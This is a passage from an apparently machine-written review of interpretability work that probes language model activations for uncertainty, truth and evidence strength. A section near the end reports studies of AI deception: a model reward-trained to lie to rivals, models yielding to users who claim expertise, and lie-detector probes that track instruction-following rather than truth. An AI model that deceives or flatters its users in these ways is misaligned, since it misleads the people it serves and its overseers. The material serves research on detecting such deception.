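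Lepori and colleagues compared their directions with graded human judgements. They scored each sentence along three of the directions and fitted a regression to predict how many people would call the event possible. Each prediction came from a regression fitted to the other sentences. These are the results for the model Gemma-2-9B on someone who is about to stay awake for a given time:

| Time awake | People answering "possible" | Prediction from directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
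|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations clearly contained graded information that the sentence probabilities lacked. However, the regression was fitted to graded human answers. If a direction fitted only to the extremes also placed the middle cases correctly between them, that would be stronger evidence that the model itself uses a scale.

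### Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty

Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, took a different approach and measured how far an activation moves when the wording becomes less certain. Their Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU) at layer ℓ is

MSU(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(ℓ, certain) − hᵢ(ℓ, uncertain)‖

Here N is the number of pairs, h is the activation at the last token, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Sridhar and colleagues used 3,114 pairs and three small models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, MSU rose from 2.67 at layer 0 to 31.96 at layer 15, the last layer. The average across layers was 9.4 for that model, 11.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 17.0 for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. They conclude that deeper layers increasingly encode uncertainty.

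MSU is not normalised, though, so it also rises when activations get longer. Suppose the certain version gives (3, 4) and the uncertain version gives (4, 3). Both have length 5, and they are 1.41 apart. If a later layer multiplies both by 12, the distance grows to 16.97, but the angle between them stays the same and a probe could not separate them any better. Dividing the distance by the average length gives 0.28 at both layers.

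Activations get longer with depth because each layer adds its output to the running total. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work from 2023 that found exponential growth in several models. The extra length has little effect on later computation because each layer rescales its input before using it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that this rescaling discards differences in length between tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the next layer's computation depends far more on an activation's direction than on its length.

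The rise from 2.67 to 31.96 is twelvefold. If activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B also became twelve times as long over those layers, their relative sensitivity stayed the same, and if they grew more, it fell. Sridhar and colleagues do not report activation lengths, so we cannot conclude from this result that deeper layers contain more information about uncertainty.

A bigger problem is that the two prompts in each pair differ only in their final letter, and the activation comes from that letter. A typical prompt shows a sentence about how governments and technology companies should protect online privacy, with the verb missing. It offers "A) Must" and "B) Might" as replacements, then begins the answer with either "(A" or "(B", so both versions contain both verbs. In the printed examples, A is always the certain option. Much of the distance could simply reflect the difference between the letters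 A and B, and so could the separate clusters that Sridhar and colleagues found when they plotted the activations.

Despite the paper's title, the sentences come from a collection of claims about policy, not from medical records. Many of them also don't express certainty that something is true. For example, "Governments must do more" states a duty, whereas "It must be raining" states a conclusion from evidence. Replacing "must" with "might" in a sentence about duties changes the kind of claim as well as its strength.

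Control pairs would address both the length and lettering problems. The researcher could offer "must" and "have to" as the two options, swap the letters in half the prompts, and divide the MSU of the stance pairs by that of the control pairs at the same layer. Any growth in length would affect both values, so the division would cancel it out.

Even a large distance would not guarantee that a probe can read the stance. If uncertainty shifts one pair by (3, 0) and another by (−3, 0), MSU is 3, but the average shift is zero and the shifts have no common direction. Dividing the length of the average shift by the average length of the shifts measures how well their directions agree. The ratio is 1 if all pairs move in the same direction and close to 0 if they move in unrelated directions.

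### Several signals of uncertainty

Probe accuracy doesn't depend on the overall scale of a layer's activations, since multiplying them all by 12 leaves them just as easy to separate. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) used probe accuracy to study a model's confidence in its own answers. Nine models answered questions from 16 datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and programming. Cohen and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong and trained a logistic regression at every layer to predict the mark from the activation.

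These probes worked best between half and three quarters of the way up the model. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, average accuracy peaked at layer 17 and declined gradually on both sides. MSU, by contrast, was highest at the last layer. The two studies measured different kinds of stance, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the signal is most readable where the distance is largest.

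Accuracy at the best layer ranged from 44% to 89%, depending on the model and dataset. Cohen and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 50%, which is appropriate only if correct and incorrect answers are equally common. If a model gets 70% of the questions wrong, a probe that always predicts "wrong" has 70% accuracy.

Their main finding is that the direction differs from dataset to dataset. A probe trained on one dataset often scored near chance on another, and the directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine close to 0 (a cosine of 1 would mean they point the same way).

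The low cosines are weaker evidence than they seem that the probes rely on different signals. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, and noise in the fitted weights pushes the cosine between any two probes towards that value. If two probes share a direction that accounts for a fifth of each one's length, and the rest is unrelated noise, their cosine is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, even though they rely on the same signal. The failure to transfer is stronger evidence, because probes that relied on the same signal should work on each other's data.

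There were exceptions. Probes trained on one of three collections of mathematical word problems worked well on the other two, and probes for factual questions also transferred to some extent. A plausible explanation is that the probes partly detect what makes a question hard, such as an obscure name in a trivia question or a long chain of steps in a mathematical problem. A probe could use either to predict errors. If so, the models have several representations of difficulty, but not necessarily several kinds of uncertainty.

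Cohen and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the probes more accurate and improved their transfer. However, the transfer results come from layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 15 of its instruction-tuned version. Since middle layers generally gave the best probes, some of the improvement may be due to the choice of layer. Probes had nearly the same average accuracy on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

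### True, false and neither

A model may also have no internal representation of whether a claim is true. A probe trained only on true and false statements will still label the claim true or false, just as the classifier in the worked example labelled the point (1.8, 4), which was unlike any sentence in its training data. *Does It Know?* describes an early solution, a probe trained on unlabelled text to sort inputs into true, false and uncertain.

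Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested a three-way probe (true, false or neither) on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their statements are about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half contain "not", which is known to cause problems for truth probes. For the "neither" class, they made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned whether the statements are true.

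They trained three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two, and converted the scores z into probabilities:

p(true) = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))

The formulas for the other two classes have the same form. The probabilities add up to 1, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stress that this does not make them calibrated, so statements scored 0.8 need not be true 80% of the time. They therefore used another set of labelled statements to decide when the probe should abstain.

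The three-way probe scored above 0.7 for all but one combination of model and dataset, on a measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison was a difference-of-means probe for true and false that could also answer "neither" when a score was unusual. On word meanings, with the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, it recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements. The worked example shows how this can happen. The score of (1.8, 4) is 3.6, which is well within the range of the training scores, because the score doesn't depend on the number that makes the point unusual.

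Transfer between topics was uneven. Probes trained on word meanings averaged 0.90 on cities, while those trained on cities averaged 0.62 on medicines. Each figure comes from the layer that did best on the test data, so both are somewhat inflated. The signals for true and false were usually strongest between half and three quarters of the way through the model's layers, as in the study by Cohen and colleagues. The signal for "neither" was often readable in earlier layers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that early layers respond to unfamiliar combinations of tokens. If so, the "neither" probe may detect strange names rather than the lack of a true-or-false judgment.

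Fiction makes it possible to separate the two, since "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is familiar to a model but not true of the real world. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, added such statements to the three datasets. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled either the invented or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer classified as true. They call these cases retractions:

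| Topic | Invented relabelled as true | Fictional relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Word meanings | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The invented statements caused five to eight times as many retractions as the fictional ones. There were only 1.2 to 2.5 times as many invented statements, so their number probably does not fully explain the difference. In the activations, the invented statements lay close to ordinary true and false statements, while the fictional ones formed a more distinct group. The "neither" class is therefore not uniform, and a probe trained on one type of example may not recognise the other.

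In this experiment, the probe's boundary changes while the model stays the same, although Dies and colleagues describe the retractions as unstable beliefs. They also tested behaviour directly, by putting 100 invented or fictional statements into the prompt and asking the model about a true one. The gap between the effects of invented and fictional statements was much smaller in this test. On cities, for example, models withdrew 36.3% of their judgements after invented statements and 26.1% after fictional ones. The comparison prompt had no added statements, so a long list of any kind might have caused part of both effects.

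A follow-up by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, leaves the labels alone and measures how well a belief holds up against other claims. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. For a statement P that the probe classifies as true, stability is

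γ(P) = share of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

The statements x are all those the probe does not classify as false. The researchers estimate Pr(P | x), the probability of P given x, by feeding the model the sentence "Given x, P." and applying a probe to its activations. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as true. If Pr(P | x) stays above t for 8 of 10 other statements x, γ is 0.8.

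Across 12 models, the typical stability (γ) was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. A statement's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in γ, so γ adds information. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and topic, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable beliefs of similar probability when a user repeatedly challenged them.

These probabilities come from a probe and may differ from any probability the model uses. With three classes, the threshold for belief can be as low as one third, which is lower than most people would require. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, but the researchers acknowledge that this could be because every model was tested with the same statements and method.

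### Features labelled "doubt"

All the supervised probes above depend on labels that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without such labels. It is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d and the constant c are fixed after training, while the strengths f depend on the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and discourages using many directions at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature. Researchers usually have another language model read passages in which a feature is active and then write a label for it.

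Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one from layer 5 of GPT-2 labeled "words related to doubt, disbelief, or suspicion". A second automatic label mentions skepticism. The feature is active on 0.029% of tokens. The tokens it promotes most are "skepticism" (0.90) and "skeptics" (0.86), and "skeptical" and "disbel" are also in the top ten. The list also contains unrelated fragments, such as "cius" and "chell".

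Researchers find the tokens a feature promotes by comparing the feature's direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. A high value for a token means that adding the direction would directly raise that token's score. The calculation leaves out what later layers do with the feature, so it is less informative at layer 5 than near the end of a model. One later-layer feature, at layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, promotes "skepticism", "reservations" and "doubtful". Neuronpedia lists it as "expressions of skepticism or doubt", and it is active on 0.334% of tokens.

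Such a label is good evidence that a direction is related to the vocabulary of doubt. It also gives researchers a candidate to test without having to write contrasting sentences by hand. But the feature may respond to sceptical words, to the attitude behind them, or to contexts where "skepticism" is likely to come next, as in "The committee greeted the proposal with". The promoted tokens fit the last possibility best. Neither list of top tokens includes hedges such as "might" or "perhaps", so the lists provide no evidence that these features cover uncertainty in general.

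The four crossed sentences can be used to test whether a feature represents the word "doubts" or low trust. A feature for the word should be active on "Everyone doubts the report" and "No one doubts the report". A feature for low trust should be active on "Everyone doubts the report" and "No one trusts the report". The automatic label isn't enough to tell the two features apart, because most passages in ordinary text that contain words for doubt also express doubt.

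## Ruling out word cues

In text written for other purposes, such as news reports or medical abstracts, stance and vocabulary are correlated. A researcher cannot rewrite thousands of passages so that every marker occurs equally often with each stance, as in the four crossed sentences. Researchers can instead train the probe anyway and then check how much of its success the words could explain. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, ran most of the available checks on one question, so the study illustrates what each check can and cannot show.

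### Grading the evidence behind medical claims

The study tested whether a model's activations reflect how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. It collected 45,134 short claims from public sources, for example that a certain service benefits a certain group of patients. Of these, 20,611 have an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low.

The grades come from three systems. Two are from US expert panels, one on preventive care (122 claims) and one on community health programmes (224). The third ranks the randomised trials in Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database, by risk of bias (19,870 claims). Another 395 claims describe practices that were standard until a trial overturned them, and these keep the grade they seemed to deserve before then. Trialstreamer supplies 96% of the graded claims, and its grades are relative: the top band of trials counts as moderate,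 the middle band as low and the bottom band as very low. So the study mostly tests whether activations reflect how rigorous a trial was compared with others, when the model sees only a sentence about its findings.

Tayebi Arasteh ran the claims through 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and trained a logistic regression on the last token's activation at each layer. On 3,093 test claims, the AUROC averaged over the four grades had a median of 71.8 across models and ranged from 69.5 to 75.7. (The study multiplies AUROC by 100, so 50 is guessing.)

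To place each claim on a single scale, the study also computed an expected grade:

s(h) = r₁p₁(h) + r₂p₂(h) + r₃p₃(h) + r₄p₄(h)

Here pₖ(h) is the probability the probe gives to grade k, and rₖ is the rank of that grade, from 1 to 4. Suppose 1 is very low and 4 is high. A claim with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 then scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.9. An even split between very low and high scores 2.5, as does an even split between low and moderate, so the score can't distinguish probabilities concentrated on the middle grades from probabilities split between the extremes. The median rank correlation between score and true grade was 0.372, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

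The models could not state the grades when asked. Their median accuracy was 22.2% without examples and 21.8% with eight, compared with 25% for random guessing and about 47% for the probe. But low-grade claims make up 48.5% of the test set, so a classifier that always answers "low" would slightly beat the median probe. The probe had also learned the dataset's grading scheme from 14,425 training claims, while the models had at most eight examples. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it ignores how often each grade is used. It was 0.342 for the probe, −0.034 for the grades stated without examples and 0.075 for those stated with examples. Something in the activations tracks the grades better than the stated answers do, and the controls can help identify it.

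### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe. The probe should now fail, and if it doesn't, information has probably leaked between the training and test sets. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), shuffled-label probes for one task had average accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. In the clinical study, the shuffled-label probes had a median AUROC of 44.8, well below that of the real probe. This shows that the activations are related to the grades, but it doesn't rule out word cues, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and grades.

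Another control randomises the model's weights instead of the labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of probes to separate true from false statements about animals. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. The probes therefore depended on something the model had learned, but that could still be which words tend to occur together.

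Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for memorising words. They were studying probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising words, so its accuracy on them shows how much it could have memorised in the real task:

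selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For stance, a researcher could randomly assign "allegedly", "certainly", "reportedly" and the other markers to two classes. If a probe scores 90% on doubt and 85% on the random classes, most of its success could come from recognising markers. The control is only useful if the training and test sets share markers. If the test markers are new, the probe cannot learn their random labels from the training data, so its control accuracy should be close to 50% whatever else it has learned.

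*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the ideal classifier for one only has to memorise each word's label. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although another comparison had suggested the opposite. Activations contain the identity of the word, which is all the control task requires, so a high control score can reflect what is in the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

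The same idea works for cues other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success was more common at earlier positions in the chain, so the probes could have learned position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. A researcher with a stance dataset could similarly shuffle labels within each template or each source.

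### Comparing the probe with the words

The usual lexical baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare words:

weight = count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts with the word)

In a collection of 1,000 claims, a word that occurs in 10 claims gets a weight of log(1,000/10) = 4.6 per occurrence, and one that occurs in 900 gets about 0.1. Tayebi Arasteh's version also used short sequences of words and characters. With these features alone, it reached an AUROC of 78.9, while the best probe on any of the 22 models reached 75.7.

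A probe that scores lower than this baseline can still pick up information the baseline lacks. To check for this, the study gave a third classifier both the activation and the baseline's score. Its AUROC was lower than the baseline's for all 22 models, by 5.6 points on average. More information cannot hurt an ideal classifier, so the drop must come from fitting thousands of additional weights to limited data. The resulting noise could hide a small extra signal, so a better test would combine only two numbers, the baseline's score and the probe's score.

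Partial correlation does something close to this. It measures how far the probe's score still follows the grade once we remove what both share with the word score:

r(probe, grade | words) = (r_pg − r_pw × r_wg) / √((1 − r_pw²)(1 − r_wg²))

The letters p, g and w stand for probe, grade and words. Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.4 with the grade, and the word score has a correlation of 0.5 with it. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the word score accounts for all of the probe's correlation with the grade. If their correlation is 0.5, the result is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2, so the word score leaves some of the probe's correlation with the grade unexplained.

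In the clinical study, the partial correlation was 0.114. Tayebi Arasteh reports that it was not significant in any of the 22 models. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the test set, because a correlation of 0.114 across 3,093 independent claims would normally be about six standard errors from zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that little of the signal survives than that none does. The remaining signal may also come from word cues, since a word classifier trained on limited data misses some cues that the probe may have detected.

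The most direct test compares nearly identical texts. The study sampled up to 20,000 pairs of claims with different grades and counted how often the probe and the word score each ranked the better-supported claim first. The probe did 8.4 points worse than the word score on both the least similar and most similar thirds of the pairs, and 8.9 points worse on the middle third. A further group for near-duplicates was empty because the corpus contained almost no near-identical claims with different grades.

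That empty group mattered most. Tayebi Arasteh argues that a word score is at chance on near-duplicates by construction, so any success there must come from something else. This is strictly true only if the two texts contain the same words. A word score easily separates "Everyone doubts the report" from "Everyone trusts the report", though they are nearly identical. The two role-swapped sentences about the editor contain exactly the same words, so the argument holds for them.

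The probes' AUROC was 11.3 points higher than that of a classifier using only length, hedge density and word frequency. So counting hedges would not have been an adequate lexical baseline, even though hedges are the most obvious cue to weak evidence. Within a single source, where the writing style is more uniform, the median AUROC was 59.9, above chance but far below the original 71.8. This suggests that much of the original result came from differences between sources.

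### New topics and other grading systems

A word that signals strong evidence on one topic may be absent or mean something else on another, so a probe that relies on topic vocabulary should fail when the topic changes. When Tayebi Arasteh held out whole topics, the median AUROC fell from 71.8 to 58.0. Results for individual topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100.0 for cardiovascular disease. The highest values occurred where a held-out topic coincided with a single source and its typical grades. The probe could score well there just by recognising the source, so the perfect score is poor evidence that it generalises across topics.

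The other test trained the probe on two of the grading systems and tested it on the third. The median was 52.0, about the same as for shuffled labels (53.1), and the fitted direction was no better aligned with the held-out system than a random direction. Removing the eight directions that best identified the source gave no stable improvement.

The probe's failure to transfer is weaker evidence against a representation of evidence strength than it looks. A panel that grades a recommendation for cancer screening and a database that ranks trials by their risk of bias measure different things, and a human expert who knew one system might not predict the other well. The two panels together also supplied only 346 claims, so some comparisons had little data. A successful transfer would have been hard to explain by vocabulary. We would expect the probe to fail if it relied on word cues, but also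 if the labels didn't agree with one another.

### Why the signal is lexical but distinct from truth

A probe for evidence strength could be detecting truth instead. In the clinical corpus, grade and truth are closely related, with a Cramér's V of 0.614 (0 means the two labels are independent, 1 that they determine each other). The grade direction predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 84.2.

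To break this link, Tayebi Arasteh built a grid with equal numbers of true and false claims within each grade. Only two grades had enough claims: low, with 2,000 true and 2,000 false, and high, with 117 of each. Most of the low-grade claims came from Evidence Inference, a dataset of trial outcomes. It had no grades, so Tayebi Arasteh assigned them by a simple rule. Tayebi Arasteh also added a false version of every significant result, with the outcome reversed, and fitted the truth direction on this dataset alone. On the grid, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 50.4, close to the 50 expected by chance. The truth direction predicted grade no better, and the two directions were perpendicular.

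This result fits the conclusion that the signal is largely lexical. Words associated with a type of study or a source can reveal the grade without revealing whether the claim is true, since a true claim that a drug increased survival and a false claim that it reduced survival use nearly the same words.

However, grade and source were confounded in the grid. Its high-grade claims were panel findings and overturned practices, while its low-grade claims were almost all from Evidence Inference. That would explain why the probe scored 99.9 at identifying grade on the grid but only 71.8 on the full corpus. The experiment shows that whatever distinguishes these sources is not a cue to truth. Testing whether evidence strength itself is separate from truth would require a corpus in which both vary within one source.

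The smallest model gave the best results. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC fell from 75.7 with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4 with 14 billion, then rose to 72.5 with 32 billion. Models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning scored 2.2 points lower than the others. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models preserve more of the text's surface statistics, which a linear probe can read directly, while larger ones transform them into more abstract features. This would make sense for a lexical signal, but the study did not test it. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so their probes have more weights to fit to the same 14,425 claims and can overfit more easily. Compressing every model's activations to the same length before probing would help distinguish the two explanations.

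### Negation and the choice of layer

A bag-of-words baseline does not rule out some word cues. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

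A probe that detects only whether the city and the country belong together would behave like those in the early layers:

| Statement | True? | Do the names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

The probe gets every plain statement right, because the last two columns agree, and every negated statement wrong, because they disagree. A bag-of-words classifier that had never seen "Paris" in training could not have used this cue, because it has no information about where Paris is. The language model has learned to associate Paris with its location from its own training data, so a probe can easily beat the lexical baseline without detecting truth.

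Poulis and colleagues followed the change through the layers by comparing two directions. One separates true from false statements but reverses when the statements are negated, and the other works for both kinds. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had found both directions at layer 12 in 2024 and proposed that models represent truth in this two-dimensional form. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the 2024 study had measured the model partway through its computation.

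Bao and colleagues attribute the problem with negation more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones about six topics, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. More capable models may well represent truth more consistently. But Bao and colleagues probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later.

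The prompt also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, and probes trained on bare statements performed much worse at certain layers. A stance probe trained only on bare sentences could fail in the same way when the sentences appear inside a question to a chatbot.

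### Labels that coincide in the training data

Truth and matching names had identical labels on the plain statements, so no amount of such data could have shown which one the probe had learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival, so the true bit is always the required answer with allies and never with rivals.

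Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always gave rivals a false answer. A truth probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals at the last layer. A probe fitted on conversations with both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's below-chance score doesn't show that the information was gone. The first probe had followed something like the expected answer. On rival trials, the labels for the expected answer are the opposite of the labels for truth, so a probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. The second probe had about twice as much training data, which could account for some of the improvement. The prompt also stated the true answer, so this probe may have read a stored copy of it.

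Lie detectors have the same problem on a larger scale. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight published probes meant to detect when a model says something false. In the test data, models give false answers while playing 15 characters with mistaken beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and truthful answers as ordinary assistants. Most probes did well, but the instruction to play a character appeared only with false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The paper therefore also tests the probes with true and false answers placed after the same instruction.

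They then built tests in which truth goes against something it usually goes with. In one of them, the model has to solve a problem such as 7 + 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data of the probe | Character instruction with false answers only | Same instruction for both answers | Truth against formatting rule |
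|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including ones where the instructions demand the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

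All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the formatting test, and the exception gave reversed results elsewhere. Models are trained both to be truthful and to follow instructions, so the two usually occur together, and the probes had evidently learned to detect instruction-following to a considerable degree.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its result on the characters is more informative, because it was not trained on any characters. They do not claim to have found every such correlation. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for specific correlations, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

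A probe trained to detect doubt could instead learn to detect something that often accompanies it, such as disagreement or refusal. The training data should therefore include sceptics who agree to help and confident speakers who refuse.

### One truth direction or many

Researchers disagree about whether models have a general direction for truth. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that they don't. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. Probes trained on similar trivia datasets worked on each other's data, but most others did not transfer. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When the researchers forced the probes to use only a few of an activation's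 3,584 numbers, most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. Probes trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for some of these results, since unrelated directions in such a large space have cosines close to 0, and a value of 0.3 would indicate considerable overlap. The small sets of numbers are not decisive either, because when several numbers carry the same information, a probe limited to a few will choose among them somewhat arbitrarily. The failure on the seventh dataset is the best evidence in the study.

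Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific directions coexist. Most of their data are statements with known truth values, divided into definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others but failed almost completely on two kinds of lies (AUROC about 0.55). In one, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the user had asked for false statements, so a true statement went against the request. Yet a single probe trained on all the data did well on everything.

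Ying and colleagues also object to comparing directions by their ordinary cosine, since it counts dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. They weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The probes a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10) point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98. But if the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, because the second dimension hardly affects either probe's score. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. This is a good reason to distrust low ordinary cosines, but it doesn't explain why probes transfer, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation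 between the two probes' scores on the test data. It is therefore bound to be high when both probes rank the same statements as true.

The two groups also measured different things, so both could be correct about their own data. Azizian and colleagues predicted whether a model's own answer was right, so their probes may partly have detected what makes a question hard, like those of Cohen and colleagues. Ying and colleagues mostly asked whether a given statement was true.

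A failed transfer does not prove that there is no shared direction. Here is an example with activations of two numbers:

| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| False | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

On both topics, the first number indicates whether a statement is true. A probe trained on topic A by subtracting the mean of the false statements from the mean of the true ones gets the direction (2, 6), which relies mainly on the second number. On topic B, it scores the true statement 2 − 18 = −16 and the false one 16, so it classifies both incorrectly. With training data from both topics, the second number averages out and the direction becomes (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly.

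A probe trained jointly on several topics can succeed even if the topics share no direction for truth. Suppose that true and false statements are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on topic A, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) on topic B. A probe trained on one topic then gives every statement from the other a score of exactly 0. Joint training still finds the direction (1, 1), which is right on both topics because it is the sum of the two separate directions. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility themselves. Azizian and colleagues found something like it in their data, where adding the separately trained probes worked about as well as training on everything at once.

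Probes trained on one type of statement worked on the other four without retraining, which is therefore the more convincing evidence for a shared direction. The evidence for a shared direction is weaker for lies told to please a user, and it depends on the model's training. Probes trained on the types other than ethics reached 0.74 on these lies before Llama-3.3-70B's chat training, but only 0.62 afterwards.

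A probe for doubt may work on sports reports but fail on medical ones. Before concluding that the model represents doubt separately for each topic, a researcher should train the probe on several other topics and test it on the medical reports again. If it works, the first probe had relied on something peculiar to sports. If it still fails, separate representations become more plausible, but the new topics may also have had too little in common with medicine for the probe to find a representation they share.

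## Telling the model's own doubt from a speaker's doubt

A probe for doubt that gives a high score to "Anna doubts that Paris is in France" may have detected Anna's doubt, the model's own doubt, or just the word "doubts". The model itself is unlikely to doubt this claim because it has seen so much evidence that Paris is in France, but with less familiar claims all three explanations are possible.

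### Eight sentences that separate the explanations

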